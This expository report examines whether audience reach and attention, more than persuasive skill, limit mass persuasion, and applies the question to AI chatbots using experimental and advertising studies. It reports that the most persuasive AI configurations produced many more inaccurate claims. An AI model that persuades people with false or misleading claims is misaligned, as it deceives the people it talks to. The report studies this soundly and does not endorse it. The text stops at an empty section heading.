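# Reach and attention as the limit on influence at societal scale

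## What reach, attention and effect per person mean

Mass persuasion is the attempt to change what a large population thinks or does. Its total effect depends on how much each contact shifts a person, how many people the persuader reaches, and how much attention those people give. A persuader who is very good with one person may still change little in a country of millions, because most people there never encounter the persuader or ignore them.

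This matters for artificial intelligence because conversational systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini ("assistants" from here on) can argue a case with one person at a time, and many people already use them for everyday tasks. In experiments, a single such conversation can shift opinions. Whether a whole society would shift is a separate question, which takes a few definitions and some arithmetic to answer.

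### Receiving a message and accepting it

Researchers at Yale University in the 1940s and 1950s divided the impact of a message into attention, comprehension and acceptance, according to The Communication Initiative's summary, *Information-Processing Paradigm*. The social psychologist William McGuire later expanded this to twelve steps, from encountering the message, through understanding, agreeing and remembering, to acting on it and making the new view part of oneself. Each step depends on success at all the earlier ones, so if 80% of the people who reach each step get past it, only about 7% of the original audience complete all twelve.

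For most purposes, it is enough to divide persuasion into two steps, reception (attention and comprehension) and yielding to what the person has received. Chaiken (1980), citing McGuire, noted that much persuasion research assumed a speaker or a message changes opinion by affecting one of these steps.

The political scientist John Zaller built a theory of public opinion on the same split. *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (Zaller, 1992) starts from the premise that people differ a great deal in how much attention they pay to politics, and therefore in which political messages they encounter. In its Receive-Accept-Sample model, a person first receives a message or misses it, then accepts or rejects it, and later answers a pollster from whatever considerations come to mind. Twenty years later, in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) called the book mainly an organisational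 achievement and listed McGuire's 1968 work among the studies it drew on.

In Zaller's model, people who follow politics closely receive most messages, but they are also the best able to notice when a message clashes with their values and reject it. The people who are easiest to reach may therefore not be the most likely to change their minds. In an invented example, an unwelcome message reaches 20% of the least attentive third of the public, and half of those who receive it accept it, so 10% of the group change their minds. In the middle third, 50% receive it and 40% of them accept it, so 20% change their minds. In the most attentive third, 90% receive it but only 10% of them accept it, so 9% change their minds.

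Dobrzynska and Blais (2005), in *The RAS Model*, tested Zaller's model on the Canadian election of 1988, which the parties fought over a single issue, free trade with the United States. They used a survey of 3,609 eligible voters, with about 80 interviewed on each of the campaign's 47 days. The results for reception roughly matched Zaller's prediction. About 65% of the most politically aware third knew where the parties stood on closer ties with the United States (the survey's nearest question to free trade itself), compared with 30% of the least aware third. The results for acceptance did not match his prediction. Among voters who had received the messages, the highly aware were no better than the rest at accepting or rejecting them according to their prior values. Dobrzynska and Blais concede that this is one election, but they point to another researcher's thirteen cases with broadly similar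 results.

So the account of who resists is doubtful, but the simpler idea that people must first receive a message, and often don't, is better supported. Even in a campaign with one overriding issue, only about half of the respondents could place the parties correctly on it.

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) applied Zaller's two steps to chatbots and found that almost all earlier work on AI persuasion had measured only the second. Experiments usually force exposure by paying or requiring participants to attend to the message. Chen and colleagues also required participants to watch a campaign video and told them to pay careful attention. They warn that both conditions probably overstate the effect the video would have in ordinary life.

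### Why attention is scarce

In the classic statement of the idea, the economist Herbert Simon (1971) argued in *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". He compared information to rabbits, which make lettuce scarce when there are many of them. Information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so a world with a great deal of information is short of attention.

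Most of the cost of information therefore falls on the recipient. Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) reprints a passage in which Simon says he told friends to work out what the *New York Times* cost them, including the time they spent reading it. The answer usually alarmed them, but not enough to make them cancel their subscriptions.

So making messages cheaper does not get a persuader more attention. If the number of messages doubles and people spend the same total time on them, the average message gets half as much time. This limit applies to a machine that writes leaflets for almost nothing. Simon also wrote that an information system relieves people's attention only if it takes in more than it gives out. An assistant that reads twenty pages and returns one paragraph meets that condition, which may be part of why people give it time that they would not give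 a leaflet.

### The basic formula

The quantities combine by multiplication:

total influence = population × share reached × average effect on those reached

Reach is the share of people who have any contact with the message. The effect per person is the average change in opinion or behaviour among those people, compared with similar people who had no contact. Total influence is the number of people who moved towards the persuader's position minus the number who moved away.

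Suppose two groups want to promote a policy in a country of 50 million adults. A team of canvassers talks to 1% of the adults, or 500,000 people, and raises support among them by 10 percentage points, which makes 50,000 new supporters. An advertising campaign reaches 60%, or 30 million people, and raises support among them by 0.5 points, which makes 150,000. The canvassers have twenty times the effect per person but gain a third as many supporters. To match the campaign, they would have to raise support by 30 points among the people they talk to, or reach 3% of adults with the same effect per person. Both changes in national opinion are small, with support across all adults rising by 0.1 points from the canvassing and 0.3 from the advertising.

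"Points" here means percentage points, so a 10-point rise means that 10 more people in every 100 support the policy. Many experiments instead report points on a 0-to-100 scale of agreement, which are not equivalent because a 10-point shift could come from everybody agreeing slightly more, with few people changing sides.

Attention enters the formula through the effect per person, where it is easy to overlook. Suppose the advertisement would move a person who watched it closely by 10 points, but only one viewer in twenty watches closely and the others ignore it. The average effect across everyone reached is then 0.5 points. On those assumptions the advertisement is as persuasive as the canvassers, and its average effect is smaller only because most viewers ignored it. Someone who multiplied the 10-point effect from a forced-exposure experiment by the advertisers' 30 million viewers would predict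 3 million new supporters, twenty times too many.

### What the formula leaves out

A single number for the effect per person does not show, among other things, how many contacts each person had or how long each one lasted. Reach counts people rather than contacts, so 30 million adults who see an advertisement five times each are still 60% of the country, although the campaign has paid for 150 million showings. From here on, exposure means who received the message, how often and for how long.

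The effect per person also depends on the time since the last contact. Zaller's model suggests one reason. Two of its axioms, as Masaryk University's *Zaller's RAS Model* words them, are that people recall recent considerations more quickly, and that they answer survey questions by averaging over whatever is most accessible at that moment. An argument heard in June is therefore likely to have less influence on a person's answer in November if they have heard other arguments since. Researchers disagree about how fast effects fade. Druckman (2022), in *A Framework for the Study of Persuasion*, quotes two careful studies, one that finds rapid decay and one that finds durable media effects, and treats duration as something each study has to state.

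The total also has to account for opposing messages. Zaller (1991), in *Information, Values, and Opinion*, extended his model to two opposing flows of communication, but Druckman finds that even leading theories of persuasion ignore competition, although much of politics consists of it. The simplest correction is to subtract the rival's effect. If a rival campaign reaches half of the 50 million adults and moves them 0.5 points the other way, it cancels 125,000 of the advertisers' 150,000 new supporters and leaves 25,000. If no one campaigned against the canvassers, they keep their 50,000 and are now ahead. Subtraction is crude because it assumes that the two effects simply add up in someone who hears both sides. The example still illustrates a disadvantage of large audiences, which is that opponents notice them.

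Influence also depends on what the persuader has changed. In his 2012 essay, Zaller discusses work by the political scientist Gabriel Lenz, who found that ordinary partisans adopt their leaders' positions on major issues but give those opinions little weight when they choose whom to support. A persuader could therefore have a large total influence on survey answers but a small one on elections. Zaller adds that leaders can hardly change some opinions at all, and gives hatred of taxes and fear of communism as examples from American history.

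All of these except the number and length of contacts tend to shrink the total, but second-hand influence can add to it. *Using Theory to Design Evaluations of Communication Campaigns*, a paper about an American anti-drug campaign, argues that campaigns may work through social and institutional paths as well as through individual exposure. For example, a viewer might repeat an argument to a friend, or a school might change its lessons. Counting only the people who saw the message directly would miss these effects.

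### What it means to call something a bottleneck

The claim examined here is that exposure limits total influence more tightly than persuasive skill does. This doesn't follow from the formula alone, because the formula is a product, and a 10% rise in either factor gives the same gain. The canvassers win 55,000 supporters whether they reach 1.1% of the country instead of 1%, or stay at 1% and move people by 11 points instead of 10.

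Reach, attention and effect per person multiply, so the same proportional improvement in any of them helps equally, even if that factor is already high. A low factor deserves special focus because it usually has more room to rise. The Communication Initiative's summary compares a campaign to a chain that cannot be stronger than its weakest link. The comparison is right about total failure, since a message nobody receives has no effect, but it is misleading in ordinary cases because reinforcing a sound link does not make a chain stronger.

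If half of the population in the example already supports the policy, no persuader can raise support by more than 50 points. The canvassers could then multiply their effect per person by at most five, but they could multiply their reach by a hundred. The advertisers could multiply their reach by only about 1.7, by going from 60% of the population to everyone. Their average effect could in principle grow a hundredfold, from 0.5 points to 50, with a factor of twenty from getting every viewer to watch closely and a factor of five from a more convincing advertisement. With these invented numbers, both groups have more room to increase exposure than persuasive skill, the canvassers mainly by reaching more people and the advertisers mainly by getting viewers to pay attention.

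The definition includes cost as well as room for improvement, because some of that room may be unattainable on any budget. Costs also behave differently for reach and effect per person. Each additional listener usually costs money to reach, so canvassers who want to double their reach must knock on about twice as many doors. A better argument, once found, can be used on every later listener at no extra cost, but a much better argument may not exist, however much a campaign spends looking for one.

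A factor is the bottleneck for a persuader when it could still rise a long way but the persuader cannot afford to raise it, so lowering the cost would greatly increase total influence. The bottleneck can therefore differ between persuaders, and it can change when technology changes the price of contact. An assistant that people already open every day might reach them almost for free, which would add a great deal to its influence if exposure is the bottleneck and much less if it is not.

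Deciding between those possibilities requires evidence on how much effects per person differ between persuaders, whether audience sizes differ more, as defenders of the claim say, and what it costs to get and keep people's attention. The rest of this report tests the claim against that evidence.

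## How much one conversation with an AI shifts a person

In what is probably the largest set of experiments on the question, one conversation with an AI moved people's average agreement with a political position by about 9 points on a 0-to-100 scale. Views of the candidates in an American presidential election shifted by 2 or 3 points. The participants had all agreed to take part in a paid study, so these figures describe the effect per person when the AI already has their attention.

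### Policies and candidates

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports an experiment in which British adults discussed politics by text with one of 19 language models. The model had instructions to argue for one of 707 positions on British issues. Participants rated their agreement with a set of political statements before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their final opinions with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The average shift was 9.4 points, or 15.2 among people who had initially disagreed with the position. The manuscript reports 76,977 participants, but a correction of February 2026 treats this as a count of responses, so the number of people is lower.

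Some participants only read a 200-word persuasive message written by one of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o or GPT-4.5. The message moved them by 6.1 or 6.9 points, depending on the model, and a conversation with the same model moved people by 2.9 or 3.6 points more. A text that takes about a minute to read therefore had roughly two-thirds of the effect of a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The British experiments were larger and could detect a moderate advantage that a smaller study might miss, so conversation probably does help, but it takes a lot of attention.

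Opinions about famous politicians are harder to change. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) summarises experiments that Hause Lin and colleagues published in *Nature*, also in December 2025. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 election. Support for the candidate the model argued for rose by around 2 to 3 points on a 0-to-100 scale, and about a third of that increase remained a month later. People who opposed the candidate shifted more than existing supporters did. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her after about six minutes.

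Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. In Massachusetts the shift reached double digits. The most likely reason for the difference is that Americans had already heard much more about Trump than about psychedelics policy. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which information persuaded voters more when it was about candidates they knew less about.

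A shift of 2 or 3 points on such a scale may also have little effect on votes. In the *Peer Review File* for the *Nature* paper, one referee doubted that the shift would matter much in a high-profile election with many competing messages. Another pointed out that a committed supporter who moves from 100 to 98 has barely changed their view, and asked how many participants had crossed the midpoint.

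### What makes a conversation more persuasive

The *Science* paper also tested which features of a model make it persuasive. The largest gains came from post-training, the training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has first learned from large amounts of text. Two versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers treat as equal in size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had post-trained them differently. A tenfold increase in the computing power used for initial training came with a gain of only 1.6 points. On that trend, a hundredfold increase beyond the largest models of the time would add 3.2 points.

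The researchers also did their own post-training. They built a reward model, a second system that predicts how far each reply will move the listener, and had the chatbot send the reply with the largest predicted effect from at least 12 candidates. This added 2.3 points to open-source models that started from 7.3, but only 0.6 to commercial models that started from 9.8, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter much.

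The model's instructions also affected how much it shifted people's views. A model told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for one told only to be as persuasive as possible. Some psychological techniques did worse than the simple instruction to be persuasive, including moral reframing, which recasts an argument in terms of the listener's own values.

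Personalisation added 0.4 points on average and never more than 1. However, the models had at most the person's initial opinion, a written explanation of it and nine facts such as age and party. An assistant could learn far more over months of use.

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of all these features had an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who initially disagreed. That is about 70% more than the average condition. It was also less accurate. The average condition produced 5.6 checkable claims per conversation, 16% of them inaccurate, while the most persuasive combination produced 22.5, 30% of them inaccurate. This raised the number of inaccurate claims per conversation from about one to about seven.

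The falsehoods seem to be a side effect of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Checking facts would not remove every problem. David Rand, a senior author of both December papers, points out in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that accurate claims can still mislead by omission.

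Asking a model to give more information may not reliably make it more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested the same information prompt in two experiments on American policies, with 19,145 people and seven leading models of 2025. The prompt did not increase persuasion overall. It made Claude and Grok slightly more persuasive, but it cut GPT-5's effect from 20 percentage points to 11, measured as the share of people who changed their position. Conversations that relied more on sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others, although the researchers did not assign that feature at random.

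### Human persuaders and campaign advertisements

Trained humans are an obvious place to look for persuaders much better than today's AI. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten British policies by text with either a person or an AI. The researchers compared their change in agreement with the policy to that of participants who had chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

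| Persuader | Preparation | Average shift (0-to-100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Received the issues 7 days ahead | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research, plus practice | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About 8 further hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
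| AI | Instructions to use information | About 13 |

The humans, except for the random members of the public, competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues. A coaching tool let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. None of the 275 debaters and members of the public outperformed the AI by more than chance would explain.

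The AI's advantage came from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When limited to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the AI did no better than the coached debaters. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation under those limits, compared with about 37 without them. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims correlated closely with the size of the shift.

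That fits the earlier British results better than it fits those of Chen and colleagues. The restriction changed the length and pace of the replies as well as the number of claims, so the experiment is better evidence that volume matters than of why it matters. Either way, reading that volume takes attention. At 294 words per reply and between six and seven turns, a participant had about 1,900 words to read.

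Campaigns mostly use advertisements, so Chen and colleagues compared chatbots with video advertisements. Some participants watched a 30-to-60-second video in favour of letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents, and others discussed the policy with a chatbot. The video raised the share of people in favour by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3. On the minimum wage, the chatbots raised opposition to an increase by 13.6 percentage points. A technical fault left the minimum-wage video blank, so for its effect the researchers used a figure of 5.9 points, adapted from an estimate in their earlier study.

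In these comparisons, the AI had about 1.5 and 2.3 times the effect of an advertisement. Vargiu and Nai suggest a much larger gap. They compare the AI experiments with a realistic estimate that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point, and conclude that AI persuasion operates "on a different scale". But the AI experiments used paid participants who answered questions straight after a conversation, while the advertising estimate is for voters in real campaigns. When paid participants watched the advertisement, it shifted them by far more than one point. Much of the apparent gap therefore seems to come from the setting, and some of the rest from the fact that people's views on a policy are easier to change than their votes.

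### What the participants had agreed to

In all the experiments, the researchers avoided the problem of getting an audience by recruiting people and paying them. In the 707-issue study, participants could leave after two turns (a turn is one message and its reply) and still be paid. On average they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes, which Hackenburg and colleagues take as a sign that people found the conversations engaging. This is reasonable evidence that people who have started such a conversation will continue it. But everyone in the sample had already signed up for a survey, so we can infer little from this about how many people would start one unprompted.

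Participants in the *Nature* experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). That could make people more guarded, although one referee in the *Peer Review File* worried that someone who chooses to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be unusually open to new arguments. By contrast, the researchers who compared AI with human experts did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or a machine.

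The expert comparison also selected for attention. The researchers excluded people who failed an automated engagement check, and the software ended any conversation in which either party was inactive for four minutes. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. Nobody argued for the opposing view, and the shifts in the table are based on ratings participants gave immediately afterwards. When the researchers asked some of them again 5 to 10 months later, most of the AI's effect had gone. In ordinary life, as Vargiu and Nai note, people can ignore a message and hear many that contradict it, which would reduce the effect. These limits don't invalidate the experiments, which were designed to measure how a conversation affects the people who have it.

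### How much room is left

The canvassers in the earlier example, who raised support by 10 points from a start of 50, could improve at most fivefold. The same limit applies to agreement on a 0-to-100 scale, where a perfect persuader would move everyone to 100. In general:

largest possible improvement = (100 − starting agreement) ÷ current effect

From the same starting point, the AI that moved people by about 13 points could move them at most just under four times as far, and the 15.9-point combination could move them about three times as far. Starting agreement varies by issue, but a lower start does not necessarily raise the limit, because people who disagree also move further. A group that starts at an average of 25 and moves by 26.1 points could move at most 2.9 times as far.

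The result is similar when measured by how many people change sides. Among participants in the expert comparison who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with human persuaders, depending on the group. A persuader who converted every initial opponent would convert about twice as many as the AI did.

The practical limit is surely lower, because this one assumes that even the most committed opponents end up in full agreement. The differences between persuaders are also fairly small. The AI had about 2.7 times the effect of a random member of the public and about 1.4 times the effect of a coached debater. Future systems may well have larger effects, but on these measures the effects cannot be ten times larger.

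The calculation applies only to persuaders who already have people's attention, unlike the advertisers in the earlier example, who could gain most by getting people to watch.

The existing effect can still matter even if AI can't become much more persuasive. If everyone in a country had a conversation that raised support for a policy by 10 percentage points, a policy with 45% support would reach 55%, a comfortable majority. An AI no more persuasive than today's could do this if it reached everyone.

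### Actions that few people take

A persuader has much more room to improve on existing methods when the behaviour is rare. Suppose that 1 person in 1,000 signs a petition without any encouragement, and that a leaflet raises this to 2 in 1,000, an effect of 0.1 percentage points. A persuader who raised the rate to 1 in 10 would have 99 times the leaflet's effect, even though 90% of the people contacted still wouldn't sign. Where existing methods achieve almost nothing, a more skilful persuader could therefore improve on them by a factor that would be impossible on an agreement scale.

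Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether talking to an AI made people more likely to sign a petition. They used eight real petitions and 14,779 British adults, who had to enter their name and email address on a separate website to sign. Conversations with an AI, which lasted seven minutes on average, raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a neutral chat. These effects match or exceed many of the results the researchers found in earlier trials of other methods, including face-to-face canvassing, although those trials varied a lot.

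The AI's advantage over human canvassers was larger for donations than for arguments about policies. In the fourth experiment of the expert comparison, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased donations by 6.6 pence per person. The AI increased them by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much, compared with less than twice as much for policies. The exact ratio is uncertain, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be between 1.5 and 11.6 pence. The canvassers also worked by text instead of face to face. And giving away part of a bonus that has just arrived is much easier than most actions a campaign wants.

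An AI that is better at changing opinions may not be better at getting people to act. In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between how far a version of the AI moved people's attitudes and how many signatures it gained. With only 15 versions in one experiment and 8 in the other, they could have missed a moderate relationship. But the information strategy, which was among the best at changing attitudes, was the worst of the eight at producing signatures. Attitudes also changed mostly among people who did not yet support the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did.

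All eight strategies raised signing by 16.2 to 23.7 percentage points, so the choice of technique made fairly little difference. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the main bottleneck for this kind of persuasion may instead be getting people to engage with the AI.

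## Why audience size varies more than persuasive power

Ben Tappin, who co-led the 707-issue experiments in Britain, argues in his essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that most studies of digital persuasion measure only the effect per person and leave out the size of the audience.

Tappin claims that widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while highly persuasive content is rarely that many times as persuasive as the average. So a typical message with a very large audience will generally have more influence than a highly persuasive one with a typical audience.

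The conclusion that reach limits influence depends on two empirical claims, that audience size varies widely and that persuasive power varies much less. If the best messages were a hundred times as persuasive as ordinary ones, audience size would have no special importance. Skill still matters, because an excellent message with a very large audience has more influence than an excellent message with a small audience or an ordinary message with a large one.

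Hackenburg and colleagues, who compared AI with human experts, cite this argument as one reason even an exceptionally persuasive AI might have limited influence. They add that an AI needs access to the platforms where people communicate, which may tighten their checks on who can use them as AI becomes more powerful.

### Comparing the two spreads

Logarithms make the comparison easier because they turn multiplication into addition:

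log(influence) = log(people reached) + log(effect per person)

A base-10 logarithm counts factors of ten, so the logarithm of 100 is 2 and that of 1,000 is 3. Multiplying a quantity by 100 adds 2 to its logarithm, and doubling it adds only about 0.3. Here are four invented messages, with the effect per person in percentage points of support:

| Message | People reached | Effect per person | New supporters | Logarithm of new supporters |
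|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical message, typical audience | 100,000 | 1 point | 1,000 | 3.0 |
| Excellent message, typical audience | 100,000 | 2 points | 2,000 | 3.3 |
| Typical message, large audience | 10 million | 1 point | 100,000 | 5.0 |
| Excellent message, large audience | 10 million | 2 points | 200,000 | 5.3 |

The typical message with a large audience wins fifty times as many supporters as the excellent message with a typical one. To measure how much each factor contributes across all four, statisticians would use the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean:

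variance of log(influence) = variance of log(people reached) + variance of log(effect per person) + 2 × covariance

The covariance measures whether the two factors rise and fall together. It is zero in the table because excellent messages are no more likely than typical ones to have a large audience. The variance of the audience term is 1 and that of the effect term is about 0.02, so audience size accounts for 98% of the differences in influence. This figure exaggerates the imbalance because variance squares differences, and an excellent message still doubles the number of supporters at any audience size.

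### How much advertisements differ in persuasiveness

The table is based on the assumption that an excellent message is twice as persuasive as a typical one, and research on political advertising can be used to check this. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 American presidential campaign while it was under way. Over 29 weeks, they showed each person in a weekly sample of 1,000 or 2,000 Americans one campaign advertisement, two campaign advertisements, or a car insurance advertisement for comparison. In total, they ran 59 experiments with 34,000 people.

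On average, an advertisement moved opinion of the candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. Voting intentions moved by 0.7 percentage points, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. Effects were similar for attack and positive advertisements, for advertisements from outside groups and from campaigns, and in battleground states and elsewhere.

These results show that the effects are small in absolute terms, but Tappin's argument requires them to be similar in proportion to one another, and the 2016 experiments provide less support for that. Coppock and colleagues estimated the standard deviation of the true effects, a measure of how far they typically lie from the average, at 0.07 points for opinion of the candidate and 2 percentage points for voting intention, both larger than the average effects. If the effects on opinion followed a bell curve, about one advertisement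 in four would have hurt its own side, and an advertisement two standard deviations above average would have had almost four times the average effect.

However, the estimates of spread are very uncertain. Statistical tests could not rule out that every advertisement had the same effect and that the weekly variation was due to chance. *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)* gives the largest weekly estimate as 0.43 points, nearly nine times the average. But with only a few hundred people in each group, some estimates will be far too high by chance.

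*How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) gives a better estimate from a much larger set of experiments. It covers 617 video advertisements that Democratic and left-leaning campaigns tested with the company Swayable in 2018 and 2020. About 500,000 people watched either an advertisement or a public service video on a subject such as smoking, then rated how likely they were to vote for a candidate. The researchers had every such experiment in Swayable's archive, so campaigns could not withhold unsuccessful tests.

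In 2018, when most of the races were for Congress or state office, the average advertisement raised support by 2.3 points on a 0-to-100 scale, and the true effects had a standard deviation of 1.4 points. (The article gives this standard deviation as 1.5, which *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* corrects.) In 2020, the average effect was 1.2 points in races below the presidency, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and 0.8 points in the presidential race, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Averaged across these elections and both measures, support and favourability, the standard deviation was 51% of the mean effect.

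With that spread, an advertisement two standard deviations above average, roughly the best one in 40, has about twice the average effect. This matches the invented table and supports Tappin's claim that persuasiveness rarely varies by factors of tens. Effects depended more on the election than on the advertisement. The average effect in 2018 was almost three times as large as in the 2020 presidential race, probably because voters knew less about the 2018 candidates, although Swayable also changed its methods between the two years.

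If proportional differences in persuasiveness follow a bell curve, the estimated ratio of 51% means that one standard deviation is a factor of about 1.6. If one standard deviation in audience size is a factor of ten, a message two standard deviations above typical would reach 100 times the typical audience. Under the formula, audience size would then account for about 96% of the differences in influence. With a factor of three, the share would be about 84%. Audience size and persuasiveness would contribute equally only if one standard deviation in audience size were also a factor of about 1.6.

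Audience sizes seem to vary widely. *Research Compendium*, a collection of research summaries, describes a study of 49 deceptive networks on Facebook and Instagram in which three of the networks reached more than 70% of all the people exposed.

### Vaccine stories on Facebook

In a 2024 study in *Science*, Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated both factors for vaccine-related links on Facebook to find out how much the links had reduced Americans' willingness to be vaccinated against COVID-19. According to VaccineNation, they defined the impact of content as a combination of exposure and persuasive influence, the same product as in the formula above.

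*Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook* (Allen, 2025) first reports experiments, with 18,725 participants in total, that measured how vaccine stories changed people's stated intention to get vaccinated. The best predictor of a harmful effect was how strongly a story implied that vaccines were dangerous to health. The researchers then used crowdsourcing and machine learning to predict the effects of 13,206 links, most of which they could not have tested individually, and combined these predictions with exposure among about 233 million American Facebook users.

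The study distinguished between misinformation that fact-checkers had flagged as false or misleading and unflagged content that encouraged doubts about vaccines. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* illustrates the first with a made-up claim about tracking microchips and the second with an accurate article about a young, healthy person who died after vaccination. The unflagged content had 46 times the total impact of the flagged misinformation.

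The unflagged content was less persuasive, as MIT Sloan (2024) reports, so the gap in views must have been even larger than the 46-fold gap in impact. If a flagged post had twice the effect per view, for example, the unflagged content would have needed 92 times as many views. Much of the unflagged content came from mainstream news outlets, and ScienceAlert reports that people viewed it hundreds of millions of times.

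This is good evidence that exposure can outweigh a large difference in content, but it doesn't measure how much individual stories vary. The figure of 46 compares the totals for two categories, and the unflagged category may have contained many more stories. Moderation may also have widened the gap, since EurekAlert! notes that flagging and debunking curbed the impact of the obvious falsehoods, which might otherwise have had a larger audience. And the outcome is a predicted change in intentions, which may overstate how many people went unvaccinated as a result.

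Even so, the study shows that researchers who measured only the effect per person would have wrongly ranked the flagged posts as the greater danger.

### Whether to buy a larger audience or a better message

Tappin's argument explains why some messages have had more influence than others, but it doesn't show that a persuader should spend the next dollar on a larger audience. That depends on how much it costs to reach more people and how much it costs to make the message more persuasive.

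Hewitt and colleagues simulated this choice for a typical US Senate campaign. They assumed that television advertising gains one vote for every $200, that a new advertisement costs $15,000 to make, and that testing costs $2.50 per participant. Given the variation they had found among real advertisements, a campaign would gain the most votes by spending about 10% to 13% of its media budget on making and testing alternatives.

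At their prices, a campaign that spends $5 million showing an average advertisement gains 25,000 votes. If it instead spends $500,000 making ten advertisements and testing them on 140,000 people, it has $4.5 million left to show the winner. If the winner is 50% more persuasive than average, the campaign gains 33,750 votes. The $500,000 adds 11,250 votes when spent on persuasiveness, but only 2,500 when spent on airtime. Persuasiveness is therefore the better investment here, even though it varies far less than audience size.

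However, this only works if the campaign can reach a large audience. With a total budget of $600,000, the same tests would leave only $100,000 for airtime, enough to gain 750 votes with the better advertisement. Spending the whole budget on airtime for an average advertisement would gain 3,000. Hewitt and colleagues therefore conclude that experiments increase the influence of money in elections, because they mainly benefit campaigns that can afford to show the winning advertisement widely.

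Campaigns have to run tests because it is hard to tell in advance which advertisements will persuade people. Hewitt and colleagues checked whether features such as tone, emotion and the choice of speaker predicted which ones worked, but only one of 39 comparisons gave a consistent, statistically significant result across elections. Stafford's *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor* discusses research by David Broockman and colleagues in which even political professionals were no better than the public at predicting which messages would persuade people.

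Stafford also argues that campaigns put too much effort into personalisation. In data he reanalysed, effectiveness varied much more between advertisements than between personalised and unpersonalised versions. A campaign would therefore gain more from finding one advertisement that works well on most people than from tailoring a weaker one to each person.

### When a better message finds a larger audience

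Audience size and persuasiveness may be related, though the calculations so far have treated them as independent. *New research suggests truth has a natural competitive edge over misinformation* (Setionago, 2026) reports on four experiments in which people found truthful messages more persuasive than false ones and were also more likely to share them. If people tend to pass on what convinces them, a more persuasive message will also reach more people.

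Separating audience size from persuasive power can be misleading when the same change increases both. Suppose a campaign rewrites a message and doubles its effect per person. So many people share the new version that its audience triples, making its influence six times as large. On the logarithmic scale, the larger audience accounts for 61% of that increase, even though the rewrite caused all of it.

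The flagged vaccine posts were more persuasive than the unflagged stories but had a much smaller audience. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) reports a similar trade-off from a field experiment during the 2024 American elections. Creators who rarely discussed politics seemed more persuasive per video, apparently because their audiences trusted them more, while mostly political creators made up for this by posting more political content. The paper describes this part of its analysis as exploratory.

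Attention makes the two factors even harder to separate. In *Notes on attention* (2025), the political scientist Alexander Coppock restates the main result of the advertising experiments, that people who attend to a message move a little in its direction, by similar amounts whatever the message. He argues that the obvious next question is what makes them listen. Survey experiments are badly suited to answering it because they pay people for their attention.

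Two advertisements that do equally well in such an experiment could therefore have very different effects in ordinary life if one gets many more viewers to watch closely. This supports the claim that exposure matters more than persuasive skill, since the difference comes from attention. But it also means that a message's designer may have more control over exposure than the size of its audience suggests.

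There may be no simple way to get attention. Coppock describes a study by Andrew Trexler in which headlines that emphasised conflict or used clickbait attracted highly engaged people but put off less engaged people. He also points out that people prefer to read things they agree with. A message that attracts a large audience by pleasing people who already agree with it may reach few of the people its author wants to persuade.

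A larger audience can be harmful if the message has the wrong effect on some of it. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health describes an experiment in which researchers repeatedly showed 845 people messages about climate change. People with a favourable view of scientific authority became more likely to support action, while those with an unfavourable view became less likely to. The logarithmic formula cannot include the negative effect on the second group, because negative numbers have no logarithm.

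### Whether conversation changes the comparison

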